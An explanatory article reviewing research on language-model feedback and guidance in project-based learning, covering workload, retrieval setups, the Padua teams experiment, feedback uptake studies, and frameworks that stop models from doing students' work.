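# Language models for feedback and guidance in project-based learning: evidence and risks

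## Project-based learning and the shortage of feedback

In project-based learning, students spend weeks on an open-ended task and learn the subject by making and revising a product, such as a computer program, a lesson plan or a redesigned appliance. The American educator William Kilpatrick popularised the idea in 1918, drawing on John Dewey's view that people learn by doing, and teachers now use it from primary school to graduate courses. The method depends heavily on students getting comments while they can still change their work, but teachers seldom have time to give them. Schools and universities have therefore begun to use large language models, AI systems that write replies to written requests, to comment on drafts, guide students through the work and help them find ideas.

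Researchers define project-based learning more narrowly. Wang, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Can project-based learning improve students’ mathematics learning outcomes*, looked for five features: a driving question that organises the work, extended inquiry, student control over planning and carrying out the work, collaboration, and a public final product.

Problem-based learning, also abbreviated "PBL", is similar to project-based learning. It developed in medical schools in the 1960s. A tutor gives a small group an open-ended problem, often a patient's case. The group lists what it knows and what it needs to find out, studies separately, and meets again to share findings. The Buck Institute for Education's *project based learning vs problem based learning vs xbl* treats this as one kind of project-based learning with more formal steps. Teachers have no agreed boundary between the two. WPI's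 *Project-based Learning, Explained*, a guide from a US university that has taught through projects for over fifty years, describes problems as generally smaller, and projects as generally more open-ended and less predictable in length. For feedback, the important difference is that students doing a project make a product, and a reader can comment on each draft of it.

A team of four undergraduates might have four weeks to redesign an electric kettle. In the first week they take an existing kettle apart, measure it and write up how it works and where it fails. In the second they research who uses kettles, compare rival models, read the safety standards and turn their findings into a list of requirements. In the third they sketch designs and build a prototype, and in the fourth they present and defend the design. *GenAI-supported project-based product design learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues,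 2026) describes a course in south-eastern China that follows much the same plan. Each week ends in a milestone, when the team hands in a draft.

Suppose the team's list of requirements in week two says only that the kettle must be "easy to pour". A teacher who reads it that week can ask "easy for whom?", and the team may talk to people with arthritis and learn that a full kettle is too heavy for them. If the teacher first asks in week four, the team will already have built its prototype around the wrong requirement, and the question can only explain a disappointing grade.

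The week-two comment is formative feedback, meaning comments on work that students can still revise, meant to improve the work rather than grade it. Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, reviewed more than a hundred publications and found that comments work better when they explain how to improve an answer than when they only mark it right or wrong. Long or complicated comments tend to go unread. She also noted that in two landmark meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones), about a third of the studies found that feedback made learning worse. Vague comments and grades that rank students against their classmates can both have this effect. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Feedback*, a guide for schools, adds that pupils need an opportunity to act on what they read, which a comment on a finished project cannot give them.

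### Where the hours go

Haswell (2005), in *Average Time-on-Course of a Writing Teacher*, allowed 20 minutes for a teacher to comment on one student essay. Apply that figure to a course with 30 teams and four milestones:

30 teams × 4 milestones × 20 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

That is a full working week of commenting during a four-week project, on top of preparing and teaching the classes. The teams also hand in each draft at the same time. Each batch takes ten hours, so a teacher who can spare two hours every weekday finishes the first batch just as the second comes in. The last team to get comments learns that it misunderstood the old kettle only after basing its requirements on that mistake.

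Twenty minutes is probably too low, because Haswell had in mind an essay by one student, while the kettle team hands in a report with drawings by four. He also allowed 20 minutes per essay for reading and grading the new draft, which would bring the total to 80 hours. Writing to each of the 120 students about their own part in the work at every milestone would take the teacher 160 hours.

Reports are also slow to assess because instructors may return to ones they have already marked. The six university instructors interviewed in *CoGrader* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) described doing this because their sense of the class's standard had shifted as they marked. In their comments, some kept to a few key points and told students to come to office hours for the rest. Heavy teaching loads leave even less time for feedback. According to TYCA (2020), an association of English teachers at US two-year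 colleges, some instructors teach as many as 200 students, against a recommended limit of 60 a term.

The shortage of feedback affects students most in the middle of a project. Chen, Zhao and colleagues observe that teachers struggle to give several teams sustained comments while the teams are developing and evaluating concepts, and that without timely support students may settle on a solution too early.

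### What a language model adds

Software has commented on student work for decades, but only where someone could predict the answers. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes two older approaches. Designers either wrote fixed messages for structured questions, such as multiple-choice items and programming exercises, or trained a classifier on past answers to pick a message from a prepared list. Systems that graded short written answers needed a lot of training data and gave little detailed feedback, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025). None of these systems helps a teacher whose 30 teams have 30 different designs, because nobody has prepared a message for a problem as specific as a kettle that is too heavy for arthritic hands.

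A language model doesn't need such a list. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from everything before it. The model writes a reply by repeatedly making this prediction and adding the result to the text. Further training makes it follow instructions. A teacher can therefore give it the team's draft, the rubric (the written criteria and levels for judging the project) and a request for two suggestions, and the most likely continuation is a comment about that draft and those criteria, even if no one has handed in a similar draft before. Many models also accept pictures, and students in the Chinese course uploaded photographs of the products they had taken apart. But the comments a model produces can be false. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on extended exchanges with language models, notes that their comments on open-ended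 writing can seem insightful and still refer to things that are not in the student's work.

Over the four weeks, the kettle team could use a model in three ways. It could ask for comments on a draft, and be told that nobody can test "easy to pour" as a requirement. It could ask for guidance between milestones, for example when it does not know how to start its user research. Or it could ask for ideas, such as twenty ways to make a full kettle feel lighter. *Generative AI in Student-Directed Projects* (Brennan, Haduong and colleagues, 2024) reports all three uses, based on interviews with 27 Harvard graduate students who spent a term designing a learning experience in a course. One student, a self-described case of "organized chaos", had a model break a twelve-week plan into weeks and days.

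Guidance of this sort can be scaffolding, which is temporary help with a task the learner cannot yet manage alone. The helper withdraws it as the learner's skill grows. Guidance can also turn into substitution, where the model does the work the student was meant to practise. One of the Harvard students asked fellow students whether they wanted to get the job done or to learn.

### Reading the evidence

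The clearest way to find out whether a model's comments help is to choose at random which students or teams receive them. With enough students or teams, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference suggests that the comments had an effect. Timetables often rule this out. In the Chinese product-design course, the university had already put students into classes, so one class of 30 worked with AI tools and the other class of 30 worked without them. A comparison between groups that were not formed at random is called a quasi-experiment, and its weakness is that the groups may differ from the start. Before the project began, the class without AI rated its skill in advanced design at 4.08 on a seven-point scale, while the class with AI rated its own at 3.43. The researchers adjusted for this gap, but they could not adjust for differences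 they had not measured.

Comparing students who did and did not receive feedback, without controlling who received it, provides even weaker evidence of its effect. In *It's Complicated*, Mihaylova (2026) followed students in a live web-development course and found that those who had earlier received model-written feedback on the same part of the course were less likely to solve steps of the final project. The feedback may have done harm, or struggling students may have received more of it. Mihaylova states that her comparisons do not identify the cause.

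To compare studies that use different tests, researchers convert the gap between two groups into an effect size:

*d* = (average score of group A − average score of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, here pooled across both groups. If students with feedback average 75, students without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. If scores also follow a bell curve, the average student with feedback scores higher than about 69 per cent of the students without it. Many papers report Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples.

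The best benchmark is *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), which pooled 435 studies of all kinds of feedback and found an average effect of *d* = 0.48. Half of its results date from 1985 or earlier, so the average does not measure the effect of feedback from language models. About 17 per cent of the individual effects were negative. Rewards and punishments averaged 0.24, while feedback that also covered how students did the work and managed their own learning averaged 0.99, though from only 42 results. Studies with a comparison group averaged 0.42, compared with 0.63 for studies that only tested the same students before and after, presumably because students improve over a term for many reasons. A large effect from a before-and-after study of an AI tool should be discounted for that reason alone.

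Chen, Zhao and colleagues used both a questionnaire, in which students rated their own understanding and skills, and course grades. The markers of the final projects did not know which class each project came from. Self-ratings can differ from performance. In a randomised trial with 248 programming students, which Chen, Haldar and colleagues summarise, 81 per cent of the students who received a model's feedback called it very or extremely useful, but they scored no better on the final test than the control group. Blind grading avoids relying on self-ratings, but a good mark for a kettle that a team designed with a model's help does not show that the same students could later do well on a new task without the model (unaided transfer).

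The last thing to check is how many independent cases a study has, which is often far fewer than its number of students. Four teammates share one kettle and one grade, so 120 students in 30 teams supply 30 grades. When students have separate scores but influence one another, statisticians estimate the loss by dividing the number of students by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

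Here *m* is the size of the team and *ρ* measures how alike teammates' scores are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' scores) to 1 (identical). With teams of four and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 120 students provide about as much information as 48 independent students. An analysis that treats all 120 as independent will make its estimates look more precise than they are.

The same problem arises when a study compares whole classes, and no formula can correct for it when there is only one class on each side. The Chinese course compared 60 students in two classes, so only more classes could separate an effect of the AI tools from the effect of a livelier group or a better time slot. The problem also arises when researchers pool studies. Wang and colleagues drew on 35 studies of mathematics projects, one of which, a doctoral dissertation, supplied five results from a single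 sample. They had to use a statistical model that does not count such results as five separate pieces of evidence.

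## Feedback on project drafts compared with a teacher's

A teacher who comments on a draft has usually written the assignment, taught the course and read the team's earlier work. A language model lacks this background unless whoever sets up the feedback supplies it with the draft.

### How a model produces comments

*Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education* (Grion, Doria and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this at the University of Padua in Italy, where teams of trainee primary teachers were designing a piece of teaching. The researchers gave the models the lecture slides, readings and reference texts, plus a document with the assignment, the teaching theory behind it and the rubric. Standing instructions told the models to respond as a university professor with expertise in teaching and assessment and to judge the project against these documents. The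 comments had to be in continuous prose, with suggestions the team could act on.

Most of a course's readings have nothing to do with any one draft. The Padua researchers therefore used retrieval-augmented generation, a method that searches the documents for relevant passages and adds them to the request. Kusam (2024), in *Generative-AI Assisted Feedback Provisioning for Project-based Learning in CS Education*, a master's thesis from the University of Michigan–Dearborn, describes a process that runs roughly like this:

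1. Software cuts the course documents into short passages.
2. A separate model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores the lists in a database.
3. When a team asks for feedback, the software converts the request in the same way and finds the passages whose lists are closest to it.
4. The software puts those passages into one request with the instructions and the draft.
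5. The model writes its comments, and the team revises the draft.

A common measure of closeness in step 3 is the cosine similarity of two lists **a** and **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Each term in the denominator is the square root of the sum of a list's squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the kettle team's phrase "easy to pour" becomes (0.9, 0.1), a lecture slide on testing products with users becomes (0.8, 0.3), and a page on electrical safety becomes (0.1, 0.9). The slide scores 0.97 and the safety page 0.22, so the model receives the slide. If the search misses the slide, the model has to comment without it, so it makes sense to send a short document such as the rubric in full every time.

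Kusam's thesis is now mainly of historical interest. Students in an undergraduate web-technology course built a website in teams of two to four, with checkpoints for the proposal, the visible pages and the database behind them. They first asked ordinary ChatGPT for feedback, and complained that it gave high-level suggestions, strayed outside the assignment and reviewed code badly. On average, they rated its comments 3 out of 5 with prompts the course had prepared and 1 out of 5 with their own. But the course prepared prompts only for the proposal and the database, so the gap may be due to the kind of work as much as the prompts.

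Kusam then fine-tuned the model (gave it extra training) on 50 examples that included comments earlier students had rated highly, let it retrieve rubrics and earlier submissions, and linked it to outside services such as the W3C validator, which checks whether a web page follows the standard. Nine students and two instructors rated the results, too few to show much. Newer models can follow a rubric without the extra training. The link to a code checker is still a good idea, because a validator applies fixed rules to the code, while a model asked to find errors may miss some and invent others.

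### What is tailored to the student

In the Padua setup, only the draft differed between teams, while the rubric, readings and instructions stayed the same. The comments were therefore specific to the task, but specific to the team only as far as its draft gave information about it. A model given the kettle team's requirements can flag "easy to pour", but it cannot take into account that one member wrote the whole document, or that the teacher raised the same point on Tuesday, unless someone adds that information.

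According to Xia, Yuruk and colleagues (*Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning*, 2026), most AI feedback relies on rubrics that experts write for a single task, and writing them is slow enough to limit how widely teachers can use the method.

Even a model given the history of a draft may make little use of it. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with university writing teachers. The study gave each model the whole essay, the paragraph to comment on, the assignment and rubric, the draft stage and, for later drafts, the comments the student had already received. It then sorted every comment by its main focus, such as the task requirements, a request for more detail, a mistake or praise.

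In the composition course, the teacher changed focus as the essays developed. On first drafts, 29 per cent of the teacher's comments concerned the requirements of the task and 27 per cent were praise. On final drafts, these shares were 7 and 85 per cent. The teacher's shares of five of the seven types of comment changed significantly at each stage, compared with three for Mistral-24B, the closest model. About half of the comments from Google's Gemini 2 Flash were requests for more detail, on both first and final drafts, and none were mainly praise.

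The teacher also treated stronger and weaker students differently. Thirty per cent of the comments to weaker students were about the requirements of the task, compared with 18 per cent for stronger students, who got more praise. Four of the models varied one type of comment between the two groups, and the other two varied none. In one example, a student had written a long, affectionate paragraph about shared hobbies. The teacher asked what central idea the details served and who the audience was, while Gemini pointed out that several sentences began with "I love".

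This comparison uses a single instructor, whose habits are not necessarily the best. The models are also old, and Almousa and colleagues note that explicit teaching instructions might change the pattern. A teacher who wants comments on a first draft to focus on its purpose should probably say so in the instructions, since these models did not infer it from the draft's stage.

Chen, Haldar and colleagues summarise a trial that directly compared tailored feedback with feedback that was the same for everyone. In the trial, 269 trainee teachers in Germany read about a fictitious teacher's decision and argued for or against it. Those who received feedback adapted to their answers then justified their views better than those who received the same feedback as everyone else, but the effect was small (Cohen's *f*² = 0.017, meaning the type of feedback accounted for under 2 per cent of the variation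 in scores).

### The Padua experiment

The Padua experiment is the most direct comparison of models and teachers on project work. The 238 students in a third-year course on assessment worked in 49 teams of four or five, and 47 teams remained after two missed the deadline. The class and the instructors developed the rubric together by studying an example of good work. Each team then handed in its project, received comments and handed in a revised version.

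Grion and colleagues call their study a quasi-experiment, but they randomly assigned the teams to one of three sources of comments. Sixteen teams got comments from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, 15 from OpenAI's GPT-o4-mini, and 16 from two expert instructors working together. The students did not know who or what had written their comments. The two instructors marked the first and revised versions of every project out of 30, without knowing which version they were reading or where the team's comments had come from. However, they may have recognised some of the 16 projects they had commented on themselves. The analysis used one score per team, not one per student.

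| Source of comments | Teams | Mean score before (SD) | Mean score after (SD) | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 16 | 24.94 (3.73) | 28.00 (0.37) | 3.06 |
| Expert instructors | 16 | 22.69 (6.24) | 27.44 (1.37) | 4.75 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 15 | 23.80 (3.28) | 27.67 (0.82) | 3.87 |
| All teams | 47 | 23.81 (4.63) | 27.70 (0.95) | 3.89 |

Average scores rose from 23.81 to 27.70, and the final scores of the three groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.384). This does not establish that the feedback sources are equally good, because an experiment with 47 teams could easily miss a real difference.

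Grion and colleagues therefore also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They decided in advance that a gap of one point out of 30 would matter. For each model, they calculated the average final score of its teams minus the average for the instructors' teams, with a 90 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the data. A model counts as equivalent to the instructors if the whole interval lies between −1 and +1. If the lower end is above −1 but the upper end is above +1, the model counts as non-inferior, meaning that it is not worse by a point or more but could be better by more than that. The interval is 90 per cent rather than the usual 95 because the method combines two tests, one for each end, and each allows a 5 per cent chance of error.

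The interval comes from this formula, where *s* is the standard deviation of the final scores in each group, *n* is the number of teams, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on the sample size:

difference ± *t* × √(*s*₁² ÷ *n*₁ + *s*₂² ÷ *n*₂)

For GPT-o4-mini the numbers are

0.23 ± 1.71 × √(0.82² ÷ 15 + 1.37² ÷ 16) = 0.23 ± 0.69

which matches the reported interval of −0.46 to 0.91, apart from rounding. All of it lies within one point of zero, so GPT-o4-mini passed as equivalent. DeepSeek R1's teams finished 0.56 points ahead of the instructors' teams, with an interval of −0.05 to 1.18. DeepSeek R1 was therefore non-inferior but not equivalent, because the data left open that its teams ended more than a point ahead.

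### How far the result can be trusted

After revision, 91 per cent of the teams scored 27 or more out of 30. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for differences between groups to appear, a problem known as a ceiling effect.

The ceiling also made the equivalence test much easier to pass. The final marks had bunched together, so their standard deviations were small and the interval for GPT-o4-mini was narrow. Before the feedback, the standard deviations were 3.28 for the GPT-o4-mini teams and 6.24 for the instructors' teams. With those figures, the same formula gives an interval of about three points either side of the difference, so no result could have passed a one-point test. The marks would have bunched in this way if all three sources were equally good, or if the rubric could not distinguish a good project from an excellent one.

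Grion and colleagues acknowledge the ceiling, but argue that it affects scores adjusted for each team's starting point less. On those scores, GPT-o4-mini's teams were 0.26 points ahead of the instructors' teams (−0.42 to 0.94) and DeepSeek R1's were 0.62 ahead (0.02 to 1.23). These intervals are about as wide as the unadjusted ones, which suggests that the ceiling compresses the adjusted scores too. The raw gains are far less certain. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in gains between the instructors' teams and the GPT-o4-mini teams runs from −4.5 to 5 points.

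The other weakness is that every team received feedback, so there was no comparison group. The average rise of 3.89 points may come partly from the comments, but the teams also had more time, a second attempt, and a rubric and a model answer that they had studied in class. Teams that did unusually badly the first time would also tend to do better the second time. Grion and colleagues write that the results are clear evidence of feedback's role in improving the projects, but this design cannot show that. They also concede elsewhere that they could not separate the effects of the individual parts of the course.

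The size of the rise, 0.84 of a standard deviation of the first scores (3.89 ÷ 4.63), is also a reason for caution. In a randomised trial that Chen, Haldar and colleagues summarise, which did have a group without feedback, a model's comments improved students' revisions of their writing by only *d* = 0.19. The tasks were different, but the gap fits the general pattern of before-and-after studies finding larger effects than controlled ones.

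Students rated the sources similarly. Of the 200 who answered a questionnaire, 98 per cent were satisfied. Their average rating of how much the comments had helped them master project design was between 4.14 and 4.22 out of 5 for every source.

The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that, in this course, teams that revised with a model's comments ended with marks about as high as teams that revised with comments from two experts. There is no sign that the models held anyone back. Other research has mostly found similar results. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) cites several studies in which students did at least as well with a model's feedback as with a person's, though it also notes some negative findings. But the Padua instructors gave the models a rubric and an example of good work, which showed what these particular teachers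 valued. The experiment did not test pasting drafts into a chatbot without these materials. Grion and colleagues say their results do not mean the two kinds of feedback are interchangeable in general.

### Comments given and comments used

The Padua researchers measured the revised projects but not feedback uptake, which covers whether students read a comment, how they judge it, whether they accept or reject it, and what they then change. Readers can't tell from the average final mark whether a team ignored excellent comments or faithfully followed a bad one.

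Whether students use feedback depends partly on the students themselves. In *The Dimensions of Abundance in AI-Generated Feedback*, Lindsay, Rodda and colleagues (2026) use the established term "feedback literacy" for the ability to assess comments, judge their usefulness, manage the emotions they provoke and act on them. They argue that universities designed their feedback around scarcity, typically with one member of staff commenting once, weeks after submission. A model can comment as often as students like, so students' time and attention become the scarce resource.

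More text can easily make this worse. In Mihaylova's study of a live web-development course, students who received longer comments were less likely to get their next submission right, went on to make more attempts and took longer to resubmit. As with her other comparisons, the cause is unclear, because students with worse errors may have received longer comments. Mihaylova proposes experiments that limit comment length, which would settle the question.

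#### A tool that students could ignore

Uptake was the main problem at Insper, a private university in São Paulo. Its final-year engineering students work on projects with companies, usually in teams of four, and each student writes a short report on their own work every two weeks. Advisers often could not tell whether a student had done little work or had just described it badly. Tavares and Soares (2025), in *Automated Formative Feedback for Short-form Writing*, added a button to the submission form that sends a draft to one of Google's Gemini Flash models.

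The student gets back a table with a row for each task in the draft, showing the evidence for it and its status. A green row means the task is fine and a red row means something is missing. A student on the kettle team who wrote "I helped with the user interviews" would get a red row, because under the tool's instructions "I helped" does not specify what the student did. The tool does not suggest better wording, and students can decide that a red row is the model's mistake. This leaves the thinking to the student, but the feedback only covers whether the report is complete and does not assess the quality of the engineering.

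Tavares and Soares offered the tool to 76 students for two rounds of reports in 2025. Sixty-nine students handed in a report in the first round and 49 in the second. The share of students handing in reports who used the tool also fell, so the drop in reports cannot fully explain the drop in use. Most users asked for feedback only once.

In each round, the tool found fewer errors on the last check than on the first for more than half of the students who used it at least twice. Tavares and Soares counted this as improvement, but a student could achieve it by adding the phrases the tool looks for, without making the report more useful to an adviser. They do not report whether advisers saw any difference. The definition of an error also changed between rounds. In the first round, only something an adviser could open, such as a link, code or a report, counted as evidence, and reading or research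 did not. In the second, a student could meet the requirement by saying what they had learned.

#### Suggestions that start from the teacher's comments

In *Evaluating an AI-Supported Revision Module for Project-Based Research in Teacher Education*, Yessimbekova, Issabekova and colleagues (2026) recorded uptake in much more detail at Zhetysu University in Kazakhstan. Trainee primary teachers each wrote up a small research project, and an instructor commented on every draft. In some seminar groups, a small model, LLaMA-2-7B, then turned the instructor's comments into suggestions for particular paragraphs. Students got up to three suggestions per section and could accept or skip each one. The model could advise a student to explain why a method suited the aim of the research, but was instructed not to write the explanation itself.

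The comparison covers 70 students who used the module and 62 who received only the instructor's comments. Two raters, who did not know which group a report came from, scored drafts and revisions from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Students with the module gained 0.99 points on both the literature review and methodology, while the others gained 0.59 on each. The groups gained equally in justifying their data, and the small difference in interpreting it was not significant.

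The effect sizes the abstract gives for these results, 0.58 and 0.52, measure the improvement from draft to revision across all 132 students, including those who never used the module, so they don't isolate its benefit. The module's advantage is the 0.40-point gap between the two groups' gains, or roughly 0.36 and 0.31 standard deviations of the draft scores. On methodology, the students with the module started behind, at 2.60 against 3.03, and finished about level, at 3.59 against 3.62, which looks more like catching up than pulling ahead. The literature review is better evidence for the module, since the groups started almost level and the students with the module finished about half a point higher.

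The comparison is a quasi-experiment because the timetable determined which seminar groups got the module. This weakens the result, as does treating students in the same seminar as independent in the analysis. Students with the module received its guidance in addition to the instructor's comments, so the study did not test whether the module could replace the instructor.

The logs show that students accepted 287 of the module's 476 suggestions (60.3 per cent) and rejected the rest. They changed 14.2 per cent of their draft text on average, compared with 8.5 per cent in the other group. They found suggestions for polishing the text most useful, rating them 4.2 out of 5, and suggestions for connecting their sources least useful, at 3.4.

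Yessimbekova and colleagues interpret the rejections as critical judgement, and some clearly were. One student skipped suggestions that would have changed the meaning of the results, because the model had no information about the classroom the project was about. Other students found that a suggestion repeated the teacher's comments, or said there were too many points at once to know where to start. A log records the same click in each case. Accepting a suggestion is ambiguous too, since it only signalled that the student meant to revise the passage. Measuring uptake properly would require comparing each suggestion with the change that followed it.

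#### Who asks for feedback

Students who ask for feedback might have done well anyway. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*. They studied 885 college students training as tutors through short online lessons, not projects. In each lesson, learners answered a question about how to respond to a pupil, and in some lessons they could then ask GPT-3.5 to explain how to improve their answer. Everyone later received standard corrective feedback and took a short test on a similar situation.

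The researchers made two comparisons:

- **Learners who received the model's feedback against everyone else.** Those who received it scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on the test, a small but statistically significant difference. But they had chosen to ask.
- **Learners who could ask for the feedback against those who could not.** This comparison does not depend on who chose to ask. Access alone made no significant difference. The estimate was slightly negative, at −0.08, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.01.

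Offering feedback has limited effect if few learners use it. According to the paper's table, learners received feedback in 568 of the 1,671 completed lessons that offered it, or about a third, although the paper's text gives a third as the share who went without. Some learners asked for feedback but got none because 15.7 per cent of requests failed for technical reasons.

To make a fairer comparison, Thomas and colleagues trained a statistical model that used behaviour such as time spent and answer length to predict how often a learner would ask for feedback. They applied it to the learners who had no access to feedback, to compare likely askers in both groups. Likely askers did better on the test even without access, which confirms that part of the apparent benefit came from differences between learners. After this adjustment, feedback had a significant benefit in two of the seven lessons,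 with effects of 0.33 and 0.28. With seven tests, at least one false positive would not be surprising.

The paper's title is therefore somewhat stronger than its results. Even so, 94 per cent of the 332 learners who rated the feedback called it helpful. Thomas and colleagues suggest the benefit might be larger if learners had to request feedback, but they did not test this.

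## Guidance during a project: helping students or doing their work

A team gets guidance earlier than comments on a draft, while it is still deciding what to make or is stuck, so guidance can more easily turn from scaffolding into substitution. The model can substitute for students by doing their work or by making decisions they should practise making themselves.

When a problem has one right answer, a tutor can identify the answer and hold it back. An open-ended project has no such answer, so designers often tell the model to ask questions instead. Ul Haq (2026), in *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human–AI cocreation*, argues that asking questions is not enough, because a question can also do the students' work.

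A model that asks "What if you designed a phone app?" supplies an idea. If the group's job is to come up with ideas, the model has done part of that job, which Ul Haq calls functional substitution. A model that asks "Could you develop the second idea?" adds no content, but it chooses which of the group's ideas deserves more work. Ul Haq calls this attentional substitution, which covers taking over the group's focus, criteria or next step. Telling a group that it has enough ideas is another example, because it ends the search on the group's behalf.

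If the kettle team asks a model what "centre of mass" means, a plain definition still leaves them to work out where the handle should go. It would do their work for them only if the assignment was to find the definition. A model can also supply an idea without doing the students' work if their task is to criticise it. Whether a reply helps students or does their work therefore depends on what they should be practising at that moment, and nobody can tell from the wording alone.

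The teacher's question about the kettle team's requirements, "easy for whom?", is a harder case. It directs the team to one line of a list, which is a choice of focus, but it is also the most useful comment they could get. Specific feedback usually directs attention in this way. Ul Haq answers that the limit covers only the decisions a teacher has assigned to the students. A teacher should therefore stop the model from pointing out a weak requirement if students are meant to learn to spot them, but can allow it if they are meant to practise repairing them. This is sensible, but it leaves the teacher to decide which skill matters more in every activity.

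### What the teacher specifies

Ul Haq's framework gives teachers a form for making that decision. It assumes that groups write short ideas in a shared digital workspace and move through six phases, from forming the group and defining the challenge to presenting the result. The name of a phase does not say enough about what students are doing, because a group can brainstorm possible definitions of a problem in one phase and possible solutions in another. The teacher therefore fills in four fields for each activity, and a rule turns each field into limits on the model:

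1. The thinking that students should practise, including how they judge their own progress and decide when to move on. The model may prompt this thinking but may not supply the result.
2. The teaching aim, such as getting every member to contribute. This determines the model's role and when it may offer help.
3. The task and what the group has written so far. This determines whether the model may comment on the whole set of ideas, a single idea, a link between ideas or the reasons for one.
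4. What the students must produce themselves. The model may not produce it, or make any decision that the first field gives to the group. The teacher writes down any exceptions, such as permission to supply a fact with its source.

Ul Haq applies the form to two techniques, brainstorming and PPCo. In brainstorming, a group collects ideas and postpones criticism. PPCo is for developing one idea the group has already chosen. The group lists the idea's pluses, then its potentials, phrases its concerns as questions, and looks for ways to overcome them. Each of these four steps has its own form because students do different work in each.

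| | Brainstorming | PPCo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A task, and then an unranked set of ideas | One idea the group has chosen |
| What students practise | Producing and combining ideas, judging their range, deciding when to stop | Judging strengths, imagining gains, framing concerns, choosing the most important one, finding fixes |
| What students must write | The ideas | The strengths, gains, concerns, fixes and revised idea |
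| What the model may comment on | The whole set | The group's entries for the current step |
| What the model may not do | Add, rank or single out ideas, or end the session | Write any of the entries, choose the main concern or start the next step |
| Unrequested help | At most once, after the group has written some ideas | At most once per step, after the group has started on it |

Ul Haq wrote good and bad replies to illustrate the difference between helping students and doing their work. In one example, a group is brainstorming ways to save energy at school. A model that replied "Why not add a school-wide competition and make that your main direction?" would supply an idea and choose the group's focus. A model that asked what kinds of possibilities the group has listed, and what else it might explore, would leave both to the students.

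The other group is using PPCo to develop a plan to seal the school's windows. It has written its concerns, none of them about cost, and has asked for help ordering them. If the model suggested starting with cost and applying for a grant, it would invent a concern, rank it first and solve it. The acceptable reply is "Which of your group's concern questions will you address first, and why?" Even this reply would break the rules if the group had not yet written its concerns.

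The acceptable replies are so general that a teacher could print them on a card. They make little use of a language model's main advantage, its ability to respond to the particular ideas a group has written. Ul Haq recognises this risk, noting that a system that refused every request would break no rules and give little help.

### Checking a reply before students see it

Writing limits into a model's instructions does not ensure that it keeps to them. Ul Haq therefore proposes a series of checks:

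1. Before the model writes anything, software looks for signs in the students' text that someone is at risk, and alerts the teacher if it finds any.
2. The software confirms that the students have asked for help, or have reached a point where the teacher allows the model to offer it. It also confirms that the teacher has approved a form for the current activity, and retrieves the teaching guidance that belongs to it.
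3. The model drafts a reply and labels it with the kind of permitted help it is giving.
4. A simple check confirms that the label is a permitted one and that the reply has the right structure and language.
5. A second language model judges whether the draft supplies the students' content, makes one of their decisions, closes the activity early or breaks its other rules. It also judges whether the reply gives the kind of help on its label.
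6. The software screens the draft for unsafe content and confirms that the group has not moved on in the meantime.

If a draft fails or the second model's result is uncertain, the software withholds the draft and may try again. If no draft passes, students who asked for help get a fixed message or a referral to the teacher, and students who did not ask see nothing.

The weak point is the second model's judgement in step 5, because that model may make the same mistakes as the one it is checking. Ul Haq wants people to label a set of test replies before any classroom uses the system, to measure how often the second model lets substitution through and how often it blocks useful help.

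The framework is a design proposal. Ul Haq did not build a working system or recruit participants, and as of October 2026 no one had tested it in a classroom. Earlier studies with the same six-phase process measured the novelty of groups' ideas and gave the groups feedback on it, but did not test these rules.

The closest working system is a programming tutor described in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026). An ordinary program sets the maximum help for each reply on an eight-step scale, another removes solution code, and a separate language model checks risky replies. As each problem was fixed, a subtler one appeared. The tutor first gave away solutions, then named the exact bug, then cited too many general facts. It eventually met all four of Pisan's criteria. But although a program can recognise solution code, no program can reliably recognise an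 idea that a group should have come up with itself.

### What students do without limits

Most students have no such system, and some teachers deliberately let them decide how to use AI. Mircea, Schmid and colleagues (2026) studied a four-month final-year course at Leibniz University Hannover in *How Do Software Engineering Students Use Generative AI in Real-World Capstone Projects?* Its 178 students worked in 18 teams to build software for outside clients, and could use AI as they liked. Of the 150 who answered a survey at the end, 139 had used AI.

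Ninety-seven students reported using AI to write or debug code and 96 to learn new technologies, but only 27 reported using it for high-level design and 25 for working out what the client needed. Most students therefore did not report using AI for the decisions that shape a project, but many used it for programming, which was one of the skills the course was teaching.

The survey also asked whether students had the model produce a solution and then checked it, or wrote their own and had the model check it. A student who starts from the model's solution may never practise finding one. But students who often worked one way also tended to work the other way often (a correlation of 0.41).

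Eighty-nine students wrote advice for future classes, most commonly to keep understanding the work, for instance by reading generated code before using it. The students were volunteers, and Mircea and colleagues acknowledge that they may be an unusually conscientious minority. Seven of the 11 clients who answered a separate survey worried that students would not understand their own projects well enough to discuss them. Mircea and colleagues recommend guidance over restriction, but they measured opinions and habits, not learning, so they cannot show that guidance would work better.

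Wang, Beigi Rizi and colleagues (2026) also looked at grades in *From Specifications to Implementation in the Gen-AI Era*. In early 2025, 69 students at the University of British Columbia worked in 18 groups to design and build a phone app with its own server. The instructors gave no guidelines on AI, but students had to report how they had used it at each milestone and estimate how much they had relied on it.

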